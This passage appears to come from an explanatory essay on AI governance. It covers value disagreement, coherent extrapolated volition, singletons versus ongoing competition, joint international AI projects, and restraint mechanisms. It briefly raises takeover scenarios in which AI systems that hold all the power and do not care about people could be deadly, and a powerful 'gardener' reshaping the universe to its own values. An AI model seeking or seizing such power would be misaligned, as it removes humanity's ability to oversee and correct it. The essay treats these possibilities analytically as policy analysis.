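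Carlsmith borrows from another of Alexander's essays, which compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track and then separate. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity. In Alexander's caricature of the extremes, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. People with limited power rarely find out how far apart their values are, but a gardener could reshape the whole universe to fit its values.

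In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what all living people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act on whatever they agreed about. This would stop a few programmers from imposing their own wishes. But it depends on people agreeing after enough reflection, which Carlsmith considers a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. If people still disagreed about most things, the AI would either do very little or have to choose whose wishes to follow. Carlsmith also asks why only humans should have a say if the world by then contains AIs whose interests matter morally.

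He suggests treating the problem as one of power as well as values. People who disagree can live together partly because none of them has absolute power, which gives them what he calls "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what the others would do with it. But spreading power around isn't enough, because several AIs that held all the power and cared nothing for people could be as deadly as a single one.

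In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A liberal society would leave them alone. If they honestly earned most of the universe's resources and turned them into paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as killing everyone to get the metal.

A power that only prevented murder, theft, slavery and torture would therefore need much less agreement about what is good than a gardener would. But it would not fully solve Alexander's problem. The rats on his island lost their art without anyone attacking the artists, and lawful competitors could likewise crowd out people who cared about things other than competing.

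### Lasting tyranny or lasting competition?

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it turned out badly, all of humanity would suffer. A bad government today has neighbours that may overtake or invade it. Its people can sometimes leave, and they can see that others live better. A world tyranny would face none of these pressures, and good enough surveillance might allow it to last forever.

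Continued competition could also end in disaster. Suppose a singleton formed today would have a 70 percent chance of being good and would last forever either way. Suppose also that competition carries a 5 percent risk of ruin each decade. The chance of avoiding ruin under competition would fall below 70 percent after about 70 years and to 36 percent after two centuries. But if people halved the risk every decade, they would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding ruin forever. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether competition can become safer over time.

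There is also a case for waiting, because people could still create a singleton later but might never be able to remove one. Alexander would probably reply that the opportunity may not last, because once AI systems hold most of the power, people may no longer be able to choose who rules.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who plan for the far future have underestimated the ordinary solution of free markets with democratic governments that correct market failures. A democratic government already has power over the companies in its territory, and voters can replace its leaders, so a referee doesn't have to be permanent or free of all incentives. But no democratic government has authority over both the United States and China.

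### Sharing the victory

Countries could try to become the single winner together. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the two sides never agreed. A joint AI project would raise the same problem, because the leader would have to share its advantage before it could be sure the others had stopped competing.

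Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", but say it has interested policymakers less than a national project. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets countries share machines that would be very expensive to build alone. Its members can still do their own physics, but a joint AI project would end the race only if its members closed their competing projects, which would require the same kind of verification as a treaty.

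The main benefit of a joint project is that its members would have less to fear from its success. In the model by Abraham and her RAND colleagues, guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits reduces the incentive to hurry. A country would also have less reason to sabotage a project it partly owned. The greatest danger might be that the host country could seize the computers. Members could guard against this by dividing control so that no country could run the AI alone.

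A leading country might also make its lead less threatening by limiting how it could use that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses speculative ways for the United States to do this. One is "geofencing", which would make a weapon work only in certain places. Checking a weapon's location is simpler than checking whether its owner is striking first, so this limit may be harder to get around. Another is to make AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure degrade automatically if there is credible evidence that the United States has broken its promise. Since the United States could secretly build replacements without the mechanism, evidence of that would have to trigger the degradation too. Rivals would then have a reason to fake the evidence.

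Countries could instead create a body with power over one narrow matter, such as the largest AI training runs. It could license these runs and shut down unlicensed ones, but would have no say over taxes, borders or ordinary trade. It would still need to track advanced chips worldwide, and its power to shut down data centres could do a lot of economic damage. Its members could require several governments to approve each shutdown, and let its powers expire every few years unless they voted to renew them. These limits would keep it well short of a singleton, which can prevent anyone from ending its rule.
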